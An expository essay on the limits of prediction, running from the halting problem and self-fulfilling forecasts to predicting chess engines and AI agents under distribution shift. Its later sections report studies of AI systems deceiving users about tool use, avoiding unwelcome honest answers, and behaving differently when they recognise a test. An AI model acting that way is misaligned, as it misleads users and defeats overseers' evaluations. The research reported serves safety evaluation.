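Suppose D receives its own text as input. If H reports that D stops, D runs forever, and if H reports that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H is supposed to do.

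D contains a copy of its predictor, H, so nobody can keep H's forecast from it. But D makes only H wrong, and a different program could predict D correctly. This matches the weaker conclusion that Lewis and Richardson accept. Suppose instead that H doesn't always finish. If H never finishes its forecast for D, D waits forever. A person who understands the construction can then see that D runs forever, although H never reports it.

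The theorem rules out a single method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will stop. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and it is easy to prove that a program will stop if it just counts down from ten and then exits. A method that returns "don't know" for some programs is also possible.

A program can always find out whether another program stops within a given number of steps. If the limit is a million steps, it can run the other program for that long and see. D can't make this method fail, because D would have to carry out the method before doing the opposite of the forecast, and that takes more than a million steps. By then, the forecast "not within a million steps" has already come true.

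The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed amount, so a program that runs on it without outside input either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. A larger computer could in principle detect which happens, but this could take far too long, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it ever prints the number 7. If you delete a program's instructions to print and add an instruction at the end to print 7, the new program prints 7 only if the original one stops. A method that could always tell whether a program prints 7 would therefore solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program.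 Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, note that no method can tell for every program whether it works as a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

### Published forecasts that come true

The lamp machine accepts only two forecasts, but many public forecasts are numbers, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and people may respond to them gradually. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not be accurate, because people would act on them and change the outcome. Two papers in 1954 showed that this does not follow. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections.

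Suppose some of a candidate's supporters drift away when she looks strong:

support = 0.6 − 0.2 × forecast

Suppose a candidate has 60% support, and publishing a forecast of her support lowers it by one fifth of the forecast figure. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, her support falls to 48%. If he publishes 48%, it falls to 50.4%. If he publishes 50%, it falls by 10 percentage points to 50%, and the forecast comes true.

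In general, at least one forecast will be correct if the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain this with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A response without jumps is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

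There may be more than one correct forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives a condition that rules this out. When the forecast is a single number, the condition is that changing the forecast by one point never changes the outcome by more than some fixed fraction of a point. In the election example, each one-point change in the forecast changes the outcome by a fifth of a point, so 50% is the only correct forecast.

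Suppose students are as likely to pass an exam as their teacher says. If she says 50%, half of them pass, and if she says 100%, they all do. Both forecasts are calibrated, but only the second is right about every student. The teacher can therefore reduce her error by changing the outcome to one that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning.

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the 1954 approach requires the forecaster to know how people will respond, including how much they will believe her. If voters in the election example react half as strongly as the pollster expects, publishing a forecast of 50% produces a result of 55%.

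Scriven objected to Simon's result because voters may react abruptly when a forecast crosses 50%, the point where a candidate goes from losing to winning. Suppose a candidate has 52% support unless the forecast shows her winning, in which case her support drops to 48%. No published number is then correct. If her support fell by only one point instead, a forecast of 51% would be correct. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

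The contrary lamp has no correct yes/no forecast because there is nothing between "on" and "off". Allowing probabilities doesn't help if the machine turns the lamp on whenever the stated chance of "on" is below 50%, and off otherwise. The forecaster's best option is to say 50%, which gives a log loss of 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, although the machine involves no chance. The equation that splits log loss into conditional entropy and divergence doesn't apply because it assumes that the outcome's probabilities don't depend on the forecast.

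A forecast can match the true probability even when a machine reacts to it, provided the machine responds randomly. If the machine turns the lamp on with a probability of one minus the forecast chance that it will be on, a forecast of 70% makes the true chance 30%, but a forecast of 50% makes it 50%. The 50% forecast is calibrated, but it doesn't indicate whether the lamp will be on today.

When the response jumps, the forecaster can randomize her forecast. Against the lamp that switches at 50%, she could choose at random between 49.9% and 50.1%. The lamp would be on half the time, and her forecasts would pass a calibration check that treats the two numbers as the same. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasts of this kind can pass a wide range of calibration checks however the outcome responds, as long as the outcome stays within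 fixed bounds. The forecaster publishes many forecasts, adjusts her rule after each outcome, and then picks at random from the rules she used. She doesn't have to know the response in advance, but she needs many chances to observe it, which elections rarely provide.

Perdomo also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. The lamp is an example, because nobody can use a forecast that is always close to 50% to work out when the lamp will be on. Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the system.

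### Processes with no shortcut

Some outcomes may be impossible to work out in advance even though they don't react to forecasts. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its result with much less work than going through its steps.

One of his best-known examples is Rule 30, which colours a row of cells black or white. To get the next row, a cell looks at the row above and becomes black in either of two cases:

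- the cell above and to its left is black, and the other two above it (directly above and above right) are both white
- the cell above and to its left is white, and at least one of the other two is black

When the pattern starts from a single black cell, the colours in its middle column look random. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell after a billion steps is to calculate all the rows before it.

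Rule 90 seems similar, but it has a shortcut. A cell becomes black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. If the first row has a single black cell, anyone can find the colour of a cell in the billionth row by comparing two numbers of about 30 binary digits each.

Irreducibility is different from chaos. A weather forecast fails because nobody knows the starting state exactly, and small errors grow. With Rule 30, the starting row is known and every step is exact, so the only obstacle is the amount of work. A chaotic process can also have a shortcut. Repeatedly doubling a number and dropping the digits before the decimal point is chaotic, but if the starting number is exactly 0.3141, the result after 1,000 steps is 0.0016. Finding it takes about ten squarings and a few other multiplications, because only the last four digits of 2^1000 matter.

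Mathematicians have proved that some tasks allow no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965, shows that computers can solve some problems in a given number of steps but not in far fewer, whatever program they run. Its proof uses another contrary machine, which runs each proposed shortcut for a limited time and then gives the opposite answer. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, which is similar to Rule 30, can carry out any computation. A general method for predicting its long-term behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem.

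These proofs don't show that any particular complicated-looking process is irreducible. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for solving three problems about Rule 30, including whether there is a shortcut for computing its middle column. His broader claim that irreducibility is common in nature is a conjecture. As Yan and Rahal argue about life outcomes, the failure of existing methods doesn't show that better ones are impossible. For example, Rule 90 would look irreducible to someone who had missed its shortcut.

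An irreducible process may still be predictable in practice. A computer that can carry out the steps ten times as fast as the process itself gets the result in a tenth of the time. Precomputation in a processor relies on the same idea. Someone who needs only a rough feature of the result, such as the share of black cells, may not have to calculate every step.

### Predictors inside the universe

The physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, later known as Laplace's demon, that knows the position and velocity of every particle and can calculate the whole future. David Wolpert, a computer scientist then at NASA, proved that no such demon could exist inside the universe it predicts. His proof, described in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, treats measuring, remembering and predicting all as processes in which a device receives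 a question about the universe and gives an answer. The proof assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and holds even if the device has unlimited computing power.

In the proof, the demon must answer a yes/no question about itself, which amounts to "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer is wrong, because answering yes makes the correct answer no, and answering no makes it yes.

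The main objection to the proof is that its conclusion is true but unsurprising. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that being part of the universe obviously constrains one's predictions about it, and that Laplace would probably have agreed, though he allowed that spelling out the assumptions can be useful. The demon fails on a question about its own answer, and a second device that received the answer could immediately check whether it was right. The proof gives no reason to think that the demon would be wrong about next month's weather.

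### Applying the argument to AI systems

According to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input is safe for humans. Their example is an AI system that runs an arbitrary program and starts hurting people if that program stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore have to solve the halting problem.

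Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this too general to show that safe AI is impossible, because a developer only has to check particular systems. But they think it puts the burden of proof on developers, since highly intelligent systems would probably be able to run any program, and language models with external memory already can. This ability alone doesn't make a system's behaviour unpredictable. Engineers prove things about particular programs even though the languages they are written in can express any program.

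Their own argument is about self-prediction. It has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated.
2. If a method existed for proving that a highly intelligent system will behave safely, the system could apply that method to itself and learn the relevant results of its deliberation in advance.

They conclude that no such method exists. The second premise depends on the method being simpler than the system, so that the system can run it. They consider building a system that can't run the method, or using a method more complex than the system, but find neither option promising.

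Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the first premise as intuitively plausible and don't claim to have proved it. It seems too strong for the way they use it, because a system can know something about its decision without knowing the decision. A chess program that checks every move against the rules before playing it can establish that all its moves will be legal before it has chosen any of them. A safety proof could likewise rule out certain actions and leave the rest open.

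Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument doesn't cover forecasts that give probabilities. People often make such forecasts about their own decisions, for example when they are highly confident that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can give reliable error margins for such forecasts of advanced AI, and suspect that intelligence makes a system harder to predict in general, but these claims are separate from their argument.

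*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines the halting problem with chaos to argue that no AI system can calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict. The paper gives only a sketch of a proof and describes its application to language models as "illustrative rather than empirical". Even if the proof works, it rules out only a method that covers every environment. Weather forecasters, for example, can estimate how many days ahead their forecasts are useful by comparing past forecasts with the actual weather.

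None of these arguments shows that an existing AI system is unpredictable. A developer who wants to know what a language model will output for a given input can run a copy first. With the same input, the same random numbers and the same order of arithmetic, the copy produces the same output. This forecast takes no shortcut, and it is correct because the original never receives it. Someone could make a contrary AI system by instructing a language model to read a forecast of its answer and give a different answer. If it followed the instruction, every forecast it read would be wrong, but as with the lamp, a forecast hidden from it could still be right.

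## Predicting the moves of a stronger player

Both players in a chess game can see the whole board and know all the rules, yet a weak player often can't guess a much stronger player's next move. One explanation is *Vinge's principle*, described in an entry of the same name on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI. Under this principle, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. An editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

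### The argument

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in 1997. Suppose an amateur claims that she can always tell what Deep Blue will play. The argument against her has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep Blue plays better than the amateur.
2. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, in the time allowed for a move, could play that move herself and so play as well as Deep Blue.
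3. Therefore the amateur can't predict Deep Blue's move in every position in the time allowed.

A weaker player will sometimes fail to predict Deep Blue's moves, but she may predict most of them. Some are easy to predict, such as when Deep Blue has only one legal move. If she predicted 95% of its moves in a 40-move game, she would miss two on average, and playing two inferior moves in their place can be enough to lose.

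A player can be hard to predict without being strong, since random moves are hard to predict too. Equally strong players may also fail to predict each other, because many positions offer several good moves. To predict a weaker player exactly, a strong player would have to know which mistakes the weaker one will make.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it chose them. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe in *Deep Blue* how the machine searched through possible continuations and scored the resulting positions on about 8,000 features. The programmers knew that this process was designed to win.

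### Why the result is easier to predict

According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the more confident someone is that a player is strong, the less sure she should be of its exact moves and the surer she should be of the result. People often leave out the part about the result.

Chess ratings show how sure she can be. In the Elo system, the expected score of the stronger player is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating advantage / 400))

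where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With an advantage of 400 points, this gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. The ratings come from the results of earlier games, so the forecast takes no understanding of chess and no knowledge of the next move.

The table also gives the entropy of the result, on the simplifying assumption that no games are drawn.

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Entropy of the result |
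|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

A spectator who thinks that four moves are equally likely has 2 bits of uncertainty about the next move alone.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares predicting a stronger player's moves to predicting a friend's route to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The friend chooses each turn based on where the car is, so uncertainty about the route doesn't add up to uncertainty about the destination. Errors in a weather forecast, by contrast, grow because nothing corrects them.

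A reader of the essay points out in a comment that a thermostat works the same way. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. So any system that keeps correcting departures from a goal, and has enough power to do so, can produce a predictable result through unpredictable steps, even if it isn't intelligent.

### A player that moves at random

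Yudkowsky notes that he would make the same forecast of the next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because in both cases he could only guess at the best move. He would still expect Kasparov to win a game between them. Arbital takes this further with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue:

1. In each position, the amateur states a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make.
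2. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities.

Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents. But she should expect to lose to Deep Blue, and she has a good chance of beating RandomBlue. If she assigns a total probability of 5% on each turn to moves that are in fact blunders, RandomBlue will make at least one blunder in 87% of 40-move games. Deep Blue will rarely play those moves, because its search usually reveals what is wrong with them.

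A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which opponent makes it. Suppose the opponent could give up its queen, and the amateur thinks there is a 10% chance that this wins by force. She assumes that Deep Blue will make the sacrifice if and only if it wins, so she gives the sacrifice a 10% chance of happening. If Deep Blue makes it, she should conclude that she has lost. RandomBlue also makes the sacrifice 10% of the time, but regardless of whether it works. If RandomBlue gives up its queen, the chance that the sacrifice works is still only 10%, so she has probably won a queen for nothing.

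She learns something new about the position from Deep Blue's move, but not from RandomBlue's. If she had unlimited time to work through Deep Blue's program, she would assign a probability of 100% to the move it was going to make. RandomBlue would then make the same move and play just as well.

This reasoning goes wrong if she is mistaken about how her opponent chooses its moves. *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), a radio story, reports a possible case from the 1997 match. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing and made a bad move that ended the game early. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, says a bug made it play at random, and that he heard Kasparov's team spent the night looking for the logic behind the move. In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and assumed it would not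 have allowed a draw.

Kasparov denied, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the random move had any effect on him. Greengard blames the second game, in which Deep Blue avoided a trap that Kasparov expected a computer to fall into and played a very strong move instead. After that, he says, Kasparov gave the computer the benefit of the doubt when it made a mistake. On either account, Kasparov treated a weak move as a strong one because he trusted Deep Blue.

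### Running a copy or taking more time

Anyone with the program and a similar computer, such as its developer, can predict its moves accurately by running it in advance. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this, because it covers only predictions made "without machine aid". The argument still holds in this case, because someone who consults a copy can also play the copy's moves, which makes the two together as strong as the program.

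A copy of Deep Blue would not always have predicted the machine's moves reliably. Deep Blue divided its search among 480 chess chips, and Campbell and colleagues say that small differences in timing affected how it assigned the work. The search could therefore vary between runs, and a copy might have chosen a different move. To rule this out, a predictor would have needed the missing information about the timings.

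Another objection, from a reader of Arbital's page, is that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A person examining one position a second without a break would need about 720 years to predict one such move. The reader concedes this is not feasible, but says the principle then applies to Deep Blue only when there is a time limit.

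A slower chess program can also make up for weaker play by taking more time. *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, a Wikipedia article, cites an estimate that searching one half-move (a move by one side) deeper adds 50 to 70 Elo points. Making up a 400-point disadvantage would then take about six to eight extra half-moves. If each one multiplied the work by five, a program that normally took three minutes per move would need between a month and a little over two years. Even then, it would only match its opponent's strength and might still choose different moves.

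These objections show that the limit is mainly one of computation. Nothing in chess is hidden from the players, and the position and the program determine the next move, apart from differences in timing. In the equation for log loss, the amateur's error is therefore part of the divergence, which a better method could in principle remove.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, instead classify the unpredictability of superhuman AI under induction, the difficulty of inferring a general rule from limited experience, and keep a separate category for limits on memory and computing power. Their choice makes sense for a predictor who has seen only a system's past behaviour, but it fits Deep Blue's programmers less well because they had the program.

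A weaker player can also learn to choose better moves without taking longer over them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from it and showed four of the world's top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better than before. The test was small, but it suggests that people can learn some of what makes a stronger player's moves surprising.

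### Simple games and unknown goals

The principle does not apply to games simple enough for people to play perfectly. Someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't lose to a superintelligent opponent, because no better play exists. They still may not be able to predict the opponent's exact moves, since several may be equally good. Arbital's statement of the principle mentions perfect play to allow for games like this.

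A more serious difficulty is that forecasting the result requires knowing what the player is trying to do. Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the airport. If there were a 10% chance that a player with a 400-point advantage had secretly agreed to lose, its expected score would fall from 0.91 to 0.82. If nobody knew whether it wanted to win or lose, knowing its skill would be little help in predicting the result.

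Arbital replies that an observer can sometimes infer a player's goal from what its earlier actions achieved. The observer may also recognise useful steps without knowing what they are for. For example, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, whatever the machine used it for. Both inferences are weaker than knowing the goal, and the first could be wrong if the player behaved well only while someone was watching.

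### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as an impossibility result for AI that is smarter than any person. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even knowing its final goals. The proof is short:

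1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, but the proof doesn't use either. Like the argument about Deep Blue, the proof shows at most that a person will fail to predict some decisions. It also holds only if the person must make the predictions unaided and fast enough to act on them. Someone who took a year to work out what a system decided in a second would not be as capable as the system in any practical sense.

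Yampolskiy accepts part of this. He says that predictions can still be better than random, and suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. The rule doesn't hold in games as simple as noughts and crosses, where a more intelligent opponent has no better moves to make. In their later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof as not rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman". They add that the proof doesn't rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough.

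Yampolskiy's paper also quotes people who think we can predict a good deal about superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competing systems would follow economic incentives in some respects, and that knowing their makers' values would help us predict what kind of world they would create. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Neither approach requires predicting individual actions.

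Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that, although people can still make AI safer, unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible forever. His proof doesn't establish that impossibility, because a safety guarantee could rule out some actions without predicting the rest, just as a chess program can check that its moves are legal. This doesn't show that anyone can give such a guarantee for a superhuman system.

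Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough. The answer depends on how much harm a single unexpected action could do. A forecaster who predicted 99.99% of a system's actions correctly would still get 100 wrong in every million. A hundred surprises in a million moves would hardly matter in chess, but one unexpected action by a system that controlled a power grid could cause a blackout.

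## An AI agent observed in one setting and used in another

Developers usually test an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, before they put it to use. The tests often differ from the real work, for example in how long the tasks last or which tools the agent can use. Engineers call this kind of difference a *distribution shift*. After a shift, an observer may be unable to predict the agent's choices even with unlimited records of its past behaviour and full knowledge of its goal.

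Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this and work out how much the records still reveal. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, make these assumptions about the agent:

1. It acts on an internal model of cause and effect, which implies what would happen after each action.
2. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility is a score for outcomes, and the observer knows what it measures.
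3. Its model is right about the setting in which the observer watched it. For every action, the model gives the correct probabilities of everything that follows there.

The observer also knows these probabilities, because he has unlimited records from the original setting, but he can't see the agent's internal model. Bellot and colleagues call anything the model implies a "belief", without claiming to describe how the agent works inside.

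### Two explanations for the same behaviour

The main example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to cure as many patients as possible. The results depend partly on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. In the original setting, 40% of patients are at level 1. A works for half of them and B works for all of them. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so an observer can predict that the agent will choose B if it has to give everyone the same treatment.

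The agent's developers now want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. B may not be the right choice for these patients, even though it has worked for every patient at that level so far. The records contain only patients who reached level 1 without the drug, and they may differ in other ways from patients who reach it because of the drug.

The table shows two internal models that the agent might have. Both divide patients into five equally common types.

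| Type | Level without the drug | Works without the drug (both models) | Works with the drug (first model) | Works with the drug (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |

With the drug, the first model gives A a success rate of 0.2 and B a rate of 0.8, so an agent with this model chooses B. The second model gives A 0.8 and B 0.4, so an agent with that model chooses A.

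More records of the same kind can't show which model the agent has, because the two models match for every patient who isn't taking the drug. The observer is in the same position as the predictor in Young's example, who sees only cases from region A. If the observer thinks the two models are equally likely, he has one bit of uncertainty about what the agent will do. Seeing it choose a treatment for one patient on the drug would remove that uncertainty.

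The agent chooses treatments using its model, which is right about the original patients but may be wrong about the new ones. Finding out which treatment works for the new patients would therefore not be enough to predict which one the agent will choose.

### When an observer can rule out an action

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in the new setting if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all but one. With two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. With ten actions, weak predictability may leave nine possible, but it can still be valuable if the action ruled out is the dangerous one.

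Their first theorem covers changes that fix a variable at a known value, as the second drug does. The observer works out the lowest and highest expected utility that each action could have in the agent's model after the change. If one action's lowest value is above another's highest, the agent won't choose the other. The theorem also shows that if no pair of actions passes this test, the observer can't rule out any action, because for any alternative to it, there is an internal model that fits the records and gives the action a higher expected utility.

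In the medical example, the observer knows how the treatments work for patients who are already at level 1, because the drug changes nothing for them. For the rest, a treatment might work for nobody or for everybody. So for each treatment

lowest value = share of patients already at level 1 × success rate among them

highest value = lowest value + share of patients not at level 1

For A, the lowest value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the highest is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. For B, the lowest is 0.4 and the highest is 1. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

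Suppose instead that 70% of the original patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates among them. A's value would be between 0.35 and 0.65, and B's between 0.70 and 1. The observer could rule out A without knowing how the other 30% would respond. Prediction therefore works best when the new condition was already common in the records and one action did much better than another under it.

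### Vaguer changes and weaker assumptions

An agent moving to another hospital, for example, may know only that its patients will differ in some way. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows which variables will change but nothing about how, the observer can't rule out any action the agent might take, whatever the records contain.

The observer can predict more if the agent also receives data about the new patients. In one version of the example, the agent moves to an older population in which 90% of patients are at level 1, but neither the agent nor the observer knows what caused the difference. The agent's preference for B over A is B's expected success rate in the agent's model minus A's. The observer can set limits on this preference, but not narrowly enough to rule out either A or B.

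They also allow the agent to be slightly wrong about the original setting, or to pursue a close substitute for the goal its developers intended. The table gives the resulting ranges for the agent's preference for B over A. If a range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

| Situation | Range of the agent's preference for B over A |
|---|---|
| Second drug, all assumptions hold | −0.40 to 0.80 |
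| Second drug, agent's probabilities off by up to 10 percentage points | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Second drug, agent counts at least 90% of real cures as successes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% of them at level 1 | −0.55 to 1 |
| Unspecified change in blood pressure | −1 to 1 |

The second row is an estimate from random sampling, and the range for the older patients may be wider than necessary. The third row assumes that the observer knows how closely the agent's goal matches the intended one. If the observer knows nothing about this, the range is again −1 to 1.

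### Judgements of fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether an agent considers its own decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if, according to the agent's model, that person would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as the other sex.

Suppose that 70% of women in a certain situation recover after a decision. In the agent's model, the share of these women who would have recovered if they had been men could be anything from 0 to 100%, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. Their recovery rate as men could therefore differ from their rate as women by anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points. Because such a range always includes zero and is always 100 points wide, an observer can never prove from behaviour that the agent considers its decision unfair, or even close to fair.

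The result for harm is less severe. Under the paper's definition, a decision harms someone if she would have done better under a default decision. The records contain the success rates of both decisions, which limit how many people could have done better under the default. The paper's introduction says observers can infer neither fairness nor harm from behaviour, but the paper's theorem on harm allows an approximate estimate.

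### Agents that don't maximise anything

These results describe an agent that consistently maximises a known utility. Real AI agents may not, which could make them easier or harder to predict. An agent that always gave treatment B out of habit would be easier to predict, since the observer could ignore its internal model. An agent with a strict rule against certain actions, a possibility that Bellot and colleagues mention, would also be easier to predict if it kept to the rule in the new setting. An agent that sometimes acted at random would be harder to predict, because it might take an action that the theorem rules out.

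There is some evidence that language models have consistent preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start work on whichever they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to have circular ones, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investments with different risks and returns, and also broadly supports treating them as having stable preferences.

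Consistent preferences help an observer predict a model's behavior only if he knows what they are. Models in the study by Wang and colleagues tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. A developer who assumes that a model's utility is whatever its training rewarded could therefore be wrong.

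A preference measured in one setting may also have no effect in another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models make many choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fitted a utility for each model, which predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. They then told each model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. The judges were language models that didn't know which outcome was on offer. They preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

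The models could adjust the quality of their work. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. When the prize money would go to a harmful cause, the judges preferred the result to work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. So the consequences had some effect on the models' work, but the fitted utilities failed to predict how well the models would write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that the results of tests of whether language models choose like rational consumers depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

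Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the opposite possibility, that models' mistakes follow no consistent aim. They gave models the same questions and programming tasks many times, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be divided into bias, which comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance, which comes from making different ones. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent. The leading models in the study, Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all date from 2025.

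This is compatible with the finding that preferences become more consistent with capability, because Wang and colleagues measured single choices between tasks, while Hägele and colleagues measured errors on long tasks with a correct answer. An observer who knows an agent's preferences may therefore still be unable to predict how a long task will go wrong. But the observer can estimate how often each kind of mistake happens by having the agent repeat the task under the same conditions.

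### Trials under the new conditions

The most direct way to narrow the range is to watch the agent under the new conditions. Bellot and colleagues prove that records from several settings give ranges at least as narrow as records from a single setting.

Testing an agent on a wide enough range of goals could in principle reveal much of its model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct approximately how its environment works. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Reconstructing the model this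 way requires far more than a record of an agent pursuing one goal. The proofs also assume that the agent is already competent in its environment, so they don't show what it would do in an unfamiliar one.

At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a practical way to trial a model before release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They measured how often the new model misbehaved, for example by deceiving the user about its use of tools, and compared this with its behaviour after release.

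When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the types that involved disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard test, which uses difficult prompts. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

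For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the largest error for any type of behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

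The researchers warn that their results don't show that the method works when a model gains new ways to act. Very rare failures are a separate problem because they may not appear in the sample.

Trials are more difficult for agents that use tools. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and outside services. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the trial is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with help from a copy of the program code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to outside services. They then asked a model to identify the real run in pairs of real and simulated ones. It did no better than guessing, choosing the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of this help. The simulated runs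 therefore look realistic to one model, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the agent would behave in simulation as it does in real use.

A trial can also mislead if the agent recognises it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may then behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it infers that simulated actions have no consequences. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The share for simulated conversations was much closer to the share for real ones.

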